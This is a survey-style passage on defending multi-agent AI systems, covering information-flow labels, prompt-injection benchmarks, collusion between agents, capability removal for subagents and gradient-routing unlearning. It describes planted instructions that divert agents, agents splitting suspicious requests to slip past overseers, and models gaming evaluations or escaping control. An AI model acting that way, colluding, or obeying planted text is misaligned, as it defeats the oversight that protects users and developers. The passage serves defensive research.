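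### Labels that travel with the data

To enforce that rule, the software has to track where each piece of text came from. Information-flow control does this by labeling every piece of data, an approach that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1976. The labels are ordered like military security levels, with "public" below "secret", and data may move up the order but not down. Anything made from several inputs takes the strictest of their labels.

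Here is how two labels would work with three of the laboratory's agents:

| Step | Inputs | Label of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Biology reader summarises published papers | Papers (public) | Public |
| Programmer compares the trial with the summary | Summary (public), patient table (secret) | Secret |
| Planner writes a search query for the biology reader | Researcher's question (public), programmer's result (secret) | Secret |

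The biology reader's internet access is read-only, but each search sends its terms to an outside company. The search tool therefore accepts only public text, and the software blocks the query. This rule is safe, but it also blocks queries that contain nothing about the patients, because the software can't determine which inputs influenced the planner's wording. Over a long task, more of the text becomes secret, and the agents can do less with it.

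Real systems often use finer labels. CaMeL records each value's sources and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. If a physician, a statistician and the lab head may read one file, and the statistician, the lab head and a contractor may read another, only the statistician and the lab head may read a report based on both.

Labels can also record trust, with "trusted" below "untrusted". The web page with the planted line would be untrusted, and so would the summary, the planner's message and the programmer's request to delete files. A rule against consequential actions based on untrusted data would block the deletion. The rule might also block the analysis the researcher wanted, because the programmer's instructions include the same summary.

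*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to reduce this loss. FIDES stores untrusted text under a name, such as "summary 1", and the model that plans the work can pass the text along by name without reading it. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model without tools reads the text and may answer only yes or no, or choose from a short list. The answer still comes from an untrusted source, but an answer this restricted can hardly carry a planted instruction, so a developer can decide to accept it. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed them.

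### Security gained and usefulness lost

Researchers have tested all three systems on AgentDojo or a version of it. AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with planted instructions meant to divert the agent.

| System | Models | Successful attacks, unprotected and protected | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | Completion falls from 84% to 50% |
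| Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Average of five | 12.9% and 0.0% | About 25 points lower on a separate set of industrial tasks |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |

The FIDES percentages are averages over the four kinds of task. Costa and colleagues emphasise a more flattering comparison, in which FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a simple agent under the same checks. But an operator who has no checks today would see task completion fall by 34 points. The gap should shrink with better models, and FIDES did better with o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

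The policy is meant to stop some of the lost tasks, such as banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The labels were also unusually good because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance where the attacks will come from.

Correct labels don't guarantee a sensible decision either. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without breaking any rule.

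Multi-CaMeL's average combines very different results across models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for the newer model, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model included. Ordinary CaMeL in each agent had already reduced the average success rate to 0.2%, and in every remaining successful attack, one agent had passed planted text to another as an instruction. Multi-CaMeL's extra protection closed this gap, which was small on this test.

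Most of the drop in performance comes from CaMeL, because an agent that commits to a program before it sees any data can't add a step when the data require one. On the industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the score by 21.6 points, and the separate message channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the total drop was about 14 points.

Progent interferes little with the agent's task, partly because its rules can change during the task. In a deliberately harsh test, software approved every request to loosen the rules, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the changes instead, successful attacks fell to zero. Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the rules. If the task is to buy a product, for example, an attacker may still persuade the agent to choose the attacker's product from several acceptable ones.

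Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a team with a coordinator and six subagents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But they applied a single policy to the whole team, because all the subagents worked for the same user. The result therefore supports restricting a group as a whole, but it is little evidence about giving each member its own permissions.

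Two permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. The programmer may read the patient table and may write to the planner, but the laboratory might not want it to write to the planner straight after reading the table. The method in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) checks each request against the earlier actions in the session, and narrows permissions as one agent delegates to another. On AgentDojo, this lowered task completion by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

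The main weakness of this evidence, when applied to collusion, is that all the attackers are outsiders. Ji and colleagues report that their system, SEAgent, which labels agents, tools and databases and tracks requests from one agent to the next, stopped every attack in their tests with little loss of usefulness. But they assume that agents exceed their permissions only when outside input prompts them to, which would not be true of colluding agents. Much of the protection should remain, because a reference monitor blocks a forbidden call whatever the reason for it. The protection is doubtful when every call is allowed and the harm lies in what the agents tell each other.

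### What permissions can't reach

In 1973, Lampson described a version of this difficulty, which he called the confinement problem. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which must send its owner a bill without revealing anything about the data. The customer can't protect herself by removing the program's permission to read the data or to communicate with its owner, because it needs both. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) recounts Lampson's conclusion that confining the program would require finding and closing every path by which information could pass, including paths that nobody intended for communication. Lampson suspected that this would often be impossible even in moderately complicated systems. If a path had to stay open, he suggested making it carry as little information as possible.

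Schroeder de Witt argues that the fallback of limiting how much information can leak is weaker against AI agents than against faulty programs. A faulty program doesn't select the most damaging part of a record to leak, but an agent that reasons about its audience can. Sometimes a single yes or no can cause most of the harm, such as whether a particular patient has a particular diagnosis. Limiting the amount of information therefore limits the harm only under certain conditions. Any one of these is enough: the sender isn't strategic, the two sides lack the shared expectations needed to settle on the same fact, or the limit is too tight for even the most harmful fact to get through.

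Copies of one model probably do have such shared expectations. Schroeder de Witt's argument is purely theoretical, and he accepts that the old approach still works when the harm depends on many records, because one bit of a large database is little use to someone who needs all of it to do damage.

An agent can also work out information it has no permission to read. Suppose the vaccine trial is blinded, so the programmer may see each patient's antibody level but not who received the vaccine. It could correctly guess most patients' treatment from their levels after the injection. Because the guess is based on the antibody table, the software would give it that table's label instead of the stricter label of the treatment list.

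The labels don't cover what a model learned in training. Costa and colleagues assume that the model, like the user's request, is trusted and public, so if the programmer receives only public text, anything it writes about viruses from memory is also labelled public.

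## Giving each subagent different incapacities

Information-flow labels can't track what a model learned in training. But if the programmer knew no virology, any virology in its work would have to come from a source the laboratory can monitor, such as a colleague's message or a file. Subagent access control would create this situation deliberately by making each member of a group incapable of different things.

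### Two kinds of access control

*Selective modularity* defines subagent access control as "assigning different capabilities to subagents within a scaffolded multi-agent system". The scaffold is the software that runs the agents and carries their messages. A developer could, for example, train a network with a separate module for each sensitive subject, then switch off different modules in different copies. Knowing what each copy lacks, the developer can informally infer what information the copies must be passing to each other, which should make the group easier to oversee.

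The agenda describes the proposal in only a few sentences. It leaves open whether the scheme would carry "a prohibitive cost to performance" and what kinds of monitoring it would allow. It suggests studying both questions with tools from multi-agent systems, adversarial learning and AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users.

The idea began in the paper that introduced gradient routing. In a passage headed "Towards auditable AI specialists", *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical systems: a factory-planning AI that knows enough economics to meet its targets by manipulating market prices, and a research assistant that knows enough psychology to aim for good evaluations instead of accurate answers. In both cases, the problem comes from a capability the job doesn't require. The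 paper proposes removing such capabilities, then trying to restore them through fine-tuning or automated attacks to check that they are gone. The passage discusses individual specialists, and Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler extended the idea to groups in the 2025 agenda.

The agenda's other proposal is end-user access control, or "assigning models with different capabilities to different users, based on user needs and trust". A company might reserve advanced virology for trusted scientists, for example. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) develops this proposal in more detail, starting with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system have good reason to ask it. Users would therefore have to prove who they are, and the riskiest subjects might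 require a biosafety certificate.

In one of Wybitul's designs, a model's virology knowledge is stored in a separate module, and outside software checks the user's credentials whenever that module becomes active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge. Wybitul describes this design as entirely theoretical. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends research on similar controls for cybersecurity, including ways to restrict a general-purpose model to particular defensive functions.

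Subagents normally communicate through the developer's own software, so the developer can read or block what they send. This makes leaks between subagents easier to control than leaks between human users, since a certified virologist can email an answer to an uncertified friend without the company that runs the model finding out.

### What counts as an incapacity

An agent has an incapacity if its weights don't enable it to do a type of task. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) defines a related concept, a model's privilege, as the computation the model can reach while producing an output. Lowering a model's privilege reduces what it can compute, while training it to deny access leaves the computation intact.

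Suppose the laboratory wants to keep the programmer away from virology. Its options fail in different ways:

| Limit | Does the model still know virology? | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to avoid the subject | Yes | Planted text or a persuasive colleague |
| A trained refusal | Yes | A clever prompt or some fine-tuning |
| No access to the virology papers | Yes, whatever it learned in training | Its memory, or a colleague with access |
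| An incapacity | No, or much less | A colleague, a textbook or enough retraining |

Withholding a tool from an agent is a firmer restriction than telling the agent not to use it. As *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out, an agent can't consult a document that its software gives it no access to, whatever its instructions or incentives. But if the document was in the training data, the agent may remember what it contains.

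An agent that knows virology still has that capability even if it has declined every virology question so far. Wybitul notes that safety-trained models judge whether a request is legitimate from text the user supplies, which an attacker can make up. Another agent in the group can do the same. If the planner falsely writes that the biosafety office has approved the work, the agent may well believe it.

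Researchers can't tell from an agent's answers alone whether it is declining or unable, so they look inside the model. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, call a restriction a gate if it removes the capability and a filter if it only withholds the output. They restricted a small language model and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to pick the right answers. With a filter, the model's own answers get worse while the probe still does well. On held-out biology questions, the gap between the probe's performance and the model's was 13% of the gap for a model whose answers the researchers had scrambled, so the restriction behaved mostly like a gate. The probe could still find traces of the knowledge in the model's last layer, so incapacity is probably a matter of degree.

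Whether a programming agent that lacks virology knowledge but can ask a colleague has an incapacity depends on where we draw the boundary. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes an agent that can answer from its weights, an external memory or a web search, and defines successful unlearning relative to a declared boundary around such sources. The programmer has an incapacity if the boundary surrounds only its weights, but not if it surrounds the whole team. Subagent access control only needs the incapacity to be in the programmer's weights, because the programmer's question to its colleague leaves a record.

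The incapacity may not last, though. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a loop in which knowledge flows back and forth between a model's weights and the data it retrieves, restoring what was removed. The laboratory could cause something similar by fine-tuning the programmer on records of past tasks, which would include the biology reader's messages. The programmer would then gradually learn the virology it was supposed to lack.

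The hardest case is an agent with a virology textbook in its context. It can read and reason, so it can probably do some virology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on dual-use topics related to biological threats out of a model's training data, then added circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. Adding circuit breaking improved resistance to attacks that supply the knowledge in context, so filtering alone had not fully prevented them. By contrast, *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats a model's inability to use legitimately supplied information after unlearning as a failure to fix, because users want to give models documents and ask about them.

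The laboratory can sensibly count this agent as having the capability while it has access to the textbook, though perhaps in a weaker form. The textbook then becomes an object in the access matrix, and the laboratory can decide who may open it. It can't do this with a textbook whose contents the model learned in training.

### Sixteen profiles for the vaccine laboratory

Each module is either on or off, so four removable capabilities give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles. Roland and colleagues' method can in principle provide all 16 from one training run. For the vaccine laboratory, the four capabilities might be virology, cybersecurity, programming, and knowledge of how developers train and evaluate AI systems ("oversight" in the table).

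| Subagent | Virology | Cybersecurity | Programming | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | off | off | off | on |
| Biology reader | on | off | off | off |
| Programmer | off | off | on | off |
| Reviewer | off | on | on | off |

The planner keeps its knowledge of oversight because it writes instructions for other models and judges their work. The reviewer needs programming as well as cybersecurity, since it can't find a security hole in code it can't read. It therefore knows how to write an attack, so incapacities don't replace permissions enforced outside the model. Only the reference monitor stops the reviewer from running an attack, by denying it access to the code runner.

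Say the laboratory forbids three combinations in any one agent. Virology with programming could help someone design a virus on a computer. Virology with cybersecurity could help someone steal a laboratory's data on viruses and understand what they had stolen. Cybersecurity with oversight could help an agent find its way around its own monitoring. Eight of the sixteen profiles avoid all three combinations, and the laboratory uses four of those eight. The pairs look less comfortable:

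| Pair | What they know between them | Forbidden combination |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and biology reader | Oversight, virology | None |
| Planner and programmer | Oversight, programming | None |
| Planner and reviewer | Oversight, cybersecurity, programming | Cybersecurity with oversight |
| Biology reader and programmer | Virology, programming | Virology with programming |
| Biology reader and reviewer | Virology, cybersecurity, programming | Virology with programming; virology with cybersecurity |
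| Programmer and reviewer | Programming, cybersecurity | None |

Half of the pairs together hold a combination that no member may hold alone. The laboratory can't avoid this entirely, because analysing a vaccine trial takes both virology and programming, but it can use the table to choose which channels to inspect first. It could also close the channel between the biology reader and the reviewer, which have little reason to communicate, although this won't help if the planner passes the same content between them.

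Two of the columns are speculative. Roland and colleagues trained modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language, and left other programming languages in the shared part of the network. Removing programming altogether may be much harder, because what a model learns from code might also help it with many other tasks.

### What has to be true for this to work

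The case for subagent access control depends on five claims:

1. Developers can remove a capability robustly, so that it doesn't come back with a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning.
2. They can divide the task so that no member needs a dangerous combination.
3. Whatever a member lacks must then reach it through messages.
4. Overseers can inspect those messages well enough to catch misuse.
5. The group doesn't lose so much performance that nobody wants to use it.

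The evidence is strongest for robust removal. Roland and colleagues found that models with a module switched off resisted fine-tuning on the removed subject about as well as models never trained on it. *DETER* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 1 billion parameters, actively suppressing medical knowledge during training, in addition to filtering, made it harder to bring back than filtering alone did.

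However, none of this shows what a working agent can't do. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later instruction-following training that a subagent needs. Another problem is that test results vary with the task, according to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). Like the agenda, that paper also raises the concern that a test can put information into the model.

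Dividing the task is harder when wanted and unwanted capabilities rely on the same computations, a problem called entanglement. The agenda's example is a model that should be ignorant of virology but good at predicting biology textbooks, when both draw on genetics and molecular biology. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers some evidence of this problem. Moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model and then removing them also removed knowledge of neighbouring subjects, while suppressing the answers left that neighbouring knowledge in place.

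*Selective modularity* is more hopeful about separating capabilities, because human expertise can be surprisingly narrow. For instance, a pure mathematician may struggle to learn Python. But a task sometimes requires the dangerous combination of capabilities, and dividing them among subagents won't help if a single step needs both at once.

Cloud and colleagues speculate that a developer might get around entanglement by removing the disposition to hack while leaving the many skills that security researchers and criminal hackers share. This could suit the reviewer, which needs to understand attacks. But it loses the main advantage of an incapacity, because the reviewer could still attack something if its disposition changed. Cloud and colleagues note that further training could cause such a change.

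The claim about messages holds only if the developer closes the other routes by which knowledge can reach a subagent. Tools are one such route, as the title of *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) indicates. A programmer with a search engine can look up biology without the biology reader, and shared files or memory can carry knowledge as easily as a message can. In the vaccine laboratory the programmer has no internet access, so most of these routes run through the laboratory's own software. The developer can't stop the programmer from inferring knowledge from the data it needs for its task.

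If the other routes are closed, incapacities should make subagents' messages more revealing. Two copies that both know virology can coordinate with a hint, since each can fill in the rest. A programming subagent that knows no virology needs an explanation, which is longer and gives an overseer more to notice. I think this is the best reason to expect incapacities to provide a benefit that tool permissions can't, but I'm inferring the effect, and nobody seems to have measured it.

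This arrangement could fail in several ways. The biology reader can send a finished result instead of an explanation, and the programmer can run a harmful analysis without understanding it. The biology reader can also split a suspicious request into harmless-looking ones. Wybitul describes attackers who do this to a single model by replacing a question about helping a virus avoid immune detection with a series of ordinary questions about proteins. An overseer who judges each message separately would miss the pattern.

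The overseer also needs to recognise dangerous virology, and perhaps dangerous code. If the overseer is a model, it may need the combination that the laboratory forbids. The laboratory could restrict it to approving or blocking messages, so that it can't pass its knowledge on. The overseer may also have a lot to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that actions and messages grow with the number of agents and that the interactions become harder to interpret. Four agents that can all write to each other have 12 one-way channels, while ten have 90.

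The evidence on performance is indirect and mixed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, concludes that groups consistently benefit from having agents with different abilities. But in the systems it covers, developers chose the differences to improve the group's performance, so the conclusion may not apply when abilities are removed for safety.

*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that multi-agent systems went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, and attributed this to roles that developers fix before anyone fully understands the task. Incapacities would fix roles even more firmly. If the analysis turned out to need virology, a programmer without the virology module couldn't do that part. The developer could switch the module on partway through, but would then need a rule for when to do so,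 and the agents would have a reason to ask for more than they need.

Combining several restrictions on one agent may also impair it more than each does alone. Vanagas and colleagues took 92 questions that their model answered correctly under a biology restriction and under a chemistry restriction, applied separately. With both in force, it got 3 wrong. The loss is small, but the vaccine planner has three capabilities switched off, and a planner's mistakes affect every other agent's work.

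### Removing knowledge of training and evaluation

The "oversight" column comes from another suggestion in the agenda, to remove a model's knowledge of how developers train and evaluate it. The aim is to make it harder for the model to game its evaluations, copy itself out of its developer's control, or take control of its surroundings. The agenda's hypothetical example is a physics research assistant that can hold a conversation but has no knowledge of human society, cybersecurity or its own implementation.

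Virology is fairly easy to label because much of it is in specialist papers, but information about people and how they judge AI systems appears almost everywhere, and filtering it all out might leave little to train on. The agenda's proposed solution is absorption, the tendency of a module trained on some labelled examples to take up related learning from unlabelled ones. A developer would label a few central concepts and hope the module learns the rest. None of the modules that Roland and colleagues built held this kind of knowledge, so they haven't shown that absorption would work for it.

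For the vaccine laboratory, the benefit would depend on how collusion arises. A reviewer that doesn't know what an evaluation is would struggle to plan around one. But agents can collude without planning to, as the simple pricing programs did, and a reviewer can learn to approve bad code without any concept of reward.

The agent could also infer a lot from its situation. Its instructions describe a team, its tools return error messages about forbidden actions, and its tasks may look like tests. Checking the removal is also awkward, because fine-tuning the reviewer on descriptions of evaluations to see whether the knowledge returns would teach it what it is not supposed to know.

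The planner keeps this knowledge in the matrix above. Removing it from the planner would leave two forbidden pairs instead of three. The planner might then write worse instructions, but the removal seems worth testing because the planner has more influence over the group than any other member.

### The nearest experiments

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have given subagents different incapacities and measured what the group could do, though several projects have come close.

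*ClawArena-Team* (2026) is a benchmark in which a lead agent creates subagents and chooses each one's model, tools and folders. It treats giving a subagent more than it needs as wasteful and unsafe. The lead agent can perceive only text, so it has to send images and audio to subagents that run on other models. This is a real incapacity, but it comes from the choice of models and doesn't separate dangerous knowledge between agents.

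Unlearning researchers have also begun to consider groups. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) concerns teams whose members share one model, so unlearning would give every member the same gaps. *Agentic Unlearning* leaves methods for collaborating agents to future work and warns that its tracking may miss information that passes between agents. Vanagas and colleagues include coalitions in their theory but tested individual models.

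A test could give the same tasks to three groups: identical copies, copies that differ only in their tools, and copies with different modules switched off. Comparing the last two would matter most, because tool permissions already exist and are much easier to set up than a new training method. Researchers could measure how much useful work each group finishes and how often it completes, without an overseer noticing, a task that requires a forbidden combination of capabilities.

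## Gradient routing: choosing which parameters learn from which data

Subagent access control needs a way to remove virology knowledge from one copy of a model and leave it in another. Data filtering keeps virology text away from the whole network. Gradient routing trains the network on that text but confines most of the learning to a module that the developer can later delete. Cloud and colleagues published the method in October 2024, and a successor from December 2025 fixed several of its weaknesses.

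### The algorithm

Training software treats the network's calculation as a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as a parameter, a neuron's output or the loss, and an edge runs from each quantity to every other quantity computed directly from it. In the backward pass, the software works out for each node *v* how fast the loss would change if *v* changed. Call this rate g(*v*). For the loss itself, the rate is 1. Any other node affects the loss only through the nodes *u* that it feeds into, so ordinary training adds up their contributions:

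g(*v*) = sum over *u* of [ g(*u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v* ]

Here ∂*u*/∂*v* is the rate at which *u* changes with *v*. Gradient routing puts one more number into each term:

g(*v*) = sum over *u* of [ α(*v*, *u*) × g(*u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v* ]

Cloud and colleagues call this the routed derivative. The developer sets the weight α separately for each edge and each piece of data. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training. A weight of 0 prevents the parameters behind an edge from learning through that edge from that piece of data. A weight of 0.5 halves the learning signal through the edge, and a negative weight reverses it, which makes the parameters behind the edge worse at that piece of data.

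The weights act only in the backward pass. In the forward pass the whole network, including the module, still helps to make the prediction.

Nobody sets a separate weight for every edge and every example. A developer sorts the data into a few groups, such as virology and everything else, and gives each group one mask, which is a list of weights for chosen places in the network. The added arithmetic is negligible beside the rest of training. In the sample code, one line does the masking:

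`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is a layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same number as a constant, so the backward pass stops there. Suppose the output is 5. With a mask of 1, the line gives 5 + 0, and the gradient flows normally. With a mask of 0, it gives 0 + 5, where the 5 is a constant, so no gradient gets through. With a mask of 0.3, it gives 1.5 + 3.5, and 30% of the gradient gets through. The next layer receives 5 in all three cases.

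### Masking outputs or masking updates

That line of code masks activations, the outputs of neurons. A developer can instead mask parameter updates, and the choice matters a lot.

In a chain of two weights, the input times *w*₁ gives a neuron's output, and that output times *w*₂ gives the prediction. Suppose a developer wants neither weight to learn from a virology example. A mask on the neuron's output stops the gradient before it reaches *w*₁, but *w*₂ still learns because it lies between the mask and the loss. The mask also blocks the gradient that would pass through this neuron to earlier parts of the network, including parameters the developer did want to train.

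To mask the updates, the software computes the whole gradient and then sets the entries for *w*₁ and *w*₂ to zero before it changes any parameters. Those two weights don't change, and the parameters that are allowed to learn get the same gradient as in ordinary training.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) switched to masking updates for both reasons. In a Transformer, the counterpart of *w*₂ is the second set of weights in an MLP block. Under the 2024 method, labelled text could still change any of those weights outside the module, as well as any layer that had no mask.

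### Absorption in a two-parameter network

Absorption is the reason to use gradient routing even when the developer already has labels and could delete the labelled text. A toy network shows how absorption works. The numbers are illustrative, not experimental results.

The network predicts (*a* + *b*) × *x*, where *a* stands for the main network and *b* for the module. The input *x* is always 1, the right answer is 1, and both parameters start at 0. The loss is half the squared error, so with a step size of 0.5, each update moves a parameter by half the remaining error. All three examples teach the unwanted skill. The first two are labeled, and the developer routes them to *b*. The third is unlabeled, so it updates both parameters.

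| Example | Prediction | Shortfall | *a* afterwards | *b* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The prediction is now 1 and no error remains, so further unlabelled examples change nothing. If the developer deletes *b*, only 0.125 of the skill is left.

Now suppose the developer filters out the two labelled examples. There is no module, so *a* has to learn the skill alone. The first unlabelled example raises *a* to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. With enough of them, *a* gets arbitrarily close to 1, so the network learns the skill even though the filter caught two examples out of three.

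Routing did better because *b* was already making most of the prediction when the unlabelled example arrived, which left little error for *a* to correct. If the software had switched *b* off for unlabelled examples, the prediction would have been 0 and *a* would have learned from scratch, as it did under filtering. Absorption therefore needs both parts to be active in the forward pass.

It also requires the module to start learning first. If the unlabelled example comes first, it moves both parameters to 0.5, the error disappears, and deleting *b* leaves half the skill. Real training mixes labelled and unlabelled text throughout, so the outcome depends on how quickly the module becomes useful.

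Cloud and colleagues proposed the same explanation for large networks. Labelled data creates features in the module that are useful for a wider task. Those features also help predict related unlabelled text. This lowers the error on that text, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

One of their experiments gives some evidence for this. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and, wherever the next word was "California", let the gradient through only one number in the list that represents each token. Other words, including Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, also came to depend on that number, although nobody had routed them. Adding a constant to the number made the model write about California. Related words have similar representations in ordinary models too, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

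### The first language-model experiments

Cloud and colleagues tested removal on a Transformer with 28 million parameters, which they trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. They wanted it to predict most stories well, but not the one-fifth with a tree, forest or woodland in them. Researchers call the unwanted data the forget set and the rest the retain set.

The researchers used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. First they added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP blocks. Then they trained the model from scratch and routed words from labelled tree stories to the new neurons, more strongly for words more typical of those stories. They routed "tree" fully, "bird" partly, and "room" not at all. Finally they deleted the new neurons and trained the model very briefly on 64 ordinary stories to repair the damage.

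The researchers compared this with data filtering, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) and DEMix. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representation of the forget set. DEMix gives each kind of data its own MLP, called an expert, and uses only one expert at a time. In the DEMix model, the researchers deleted the expert for tree stories.

To imitate poor labelling, they labelled only some of the tree stories and treated the rest as ordinary. Whenever any labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, and the loss was still higher after a recovery test on 64 tree stories. DEMix failed unless the labels were complete. Its ordinary expert had trained on all the unlabelled tree stories without the other expert, so it had learned about trees itself. We would expect the same from the toy network with *b* switched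 off.

With complete labels, the ranking changed. RMU produced the highest loss on tree stories, but most of that increase disappeared in the recovery test, where filtering was the most robust. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as RMU in that test after the researchers corrected for the general damage to the model.

That damage was considerable, and it grew with the amount of text routed. In a similar model's story about a girl named Lily, the characters look for a toy until "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing word is presumably "tree".

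The negative weights may cause part of the problem. For fully routed words, the original neurons had a weight of −0.75. In the toy network, this would push *a* down to −0.375 on the first labelled example while *b* rose to 0.5. The module then has to cancel the main network's errors as well as learn the task, and deleting it exposes those errors. Cloud and colleagues suspected this kind of "internal tug of war", but doubted that it explained the whole effect, because the loss also rose on words from tree stories that they hadn't routed.

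They then tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters and far cruder labels. They routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons, repaired the model with general web text, and ran a recovery test on two virology passages.

| Text | Loss before deletion | Straight after deletion | After repair and recovery test |
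|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 (up 0.182) |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 (up 0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 (up 0.032) |

A rise of 0.182 means the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability on average, compared with about 3% less on general text. The middle row rules out the possibility that the model had merely stopped saying the 20 words.

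This is still weak evidence that gradient routing can remove a dangerous capability. Deletion alone harmed performance on general text more than on virology, and the intended difference appeared only after the repair. The repair used about 4 million tokens of general text, whereas the recovery test repeated two passages for 20 steps, and a determined attacker would have more virology text than that.

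### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. It sorts training data into three groups:

- On text that a classifier confidently labels as unwanted, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the module learns.
- On text that the classifier confidently labels as harmless, the software switches the module off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
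- On everything else, training proceeds as normal.

Switching the module off departs from the 2024 rule of leaving the forward pass unchanged, but it prepares the model for the module's deletion, which had previously done a lot of damage. Unlabelled text still passes through both parts, so absorption can happen on that text.

In a first test, the researchers translated a collection of children's stories into Spanish, trained a 64-million-parameter model on both languages, and tried to remove the Spanish. The module contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. The researchers then hid the labels on a varying share of the Spanish stories.

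Whenever labels were missing, selective masking removed more of the model's Spanish than either filtering or the 2024 version did. It harmed the model's English less than the 2024 version, but more than filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. A model that is worse overall will also be worse at Spanish, so it is fairer to compare models that are equally good at English. Selective masking removed more Spanish in that comparison too.

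They also measured how much unlabelled Spanish leaked into the main network. When 20% of the Spanish text had no labels, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the module, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the whole network trains on every token the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continues, the method would suit large models, but all the models tested were tiny by current standards.

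To examine absorption more directly, the researchers took a version of the same model trained with perfect labels, turned off all the masking, and measured which parameters new text would change most. Spanish text mostly changed the module, and English text mostly changed the rest. But the main network received updates of similar size from both languages, so size alone can't explain the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

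Languages are easy to tell apart, so their second test was harder. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own article classifier. They added no errors to the labels this time, but a lot of biology appears in articles with other labels. A weak filter removed only the articles labeled biology, while a strict filter also removed those labeled medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

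The table expresses each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. The goal for biology is a high penalty.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
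| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

Selective masking removed the most knowledge of biology and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because the whole computing budget was used on the remaining articles, so these models were trained on more of them. The paper gives the general-knowledge penalty for selective masking as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Repeating the experiment with military topics instead of biology gave a similar pattern.

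The last column comes from a recovery test that fine-tuned every parameter until the model knew as much biology as one trained on everything. This took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, for a model that had undergone RMU, and 92 million tokens for one trained with selective masking. The training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need roughly two-thirds as much biology as the developer had routed to undo selective masking.

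Some of this resistance could come from the model being slightly worse in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched that of the model trained with selective masking. The masked model then took about as long to recover its biology knowledge as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, so selective masking had probably erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

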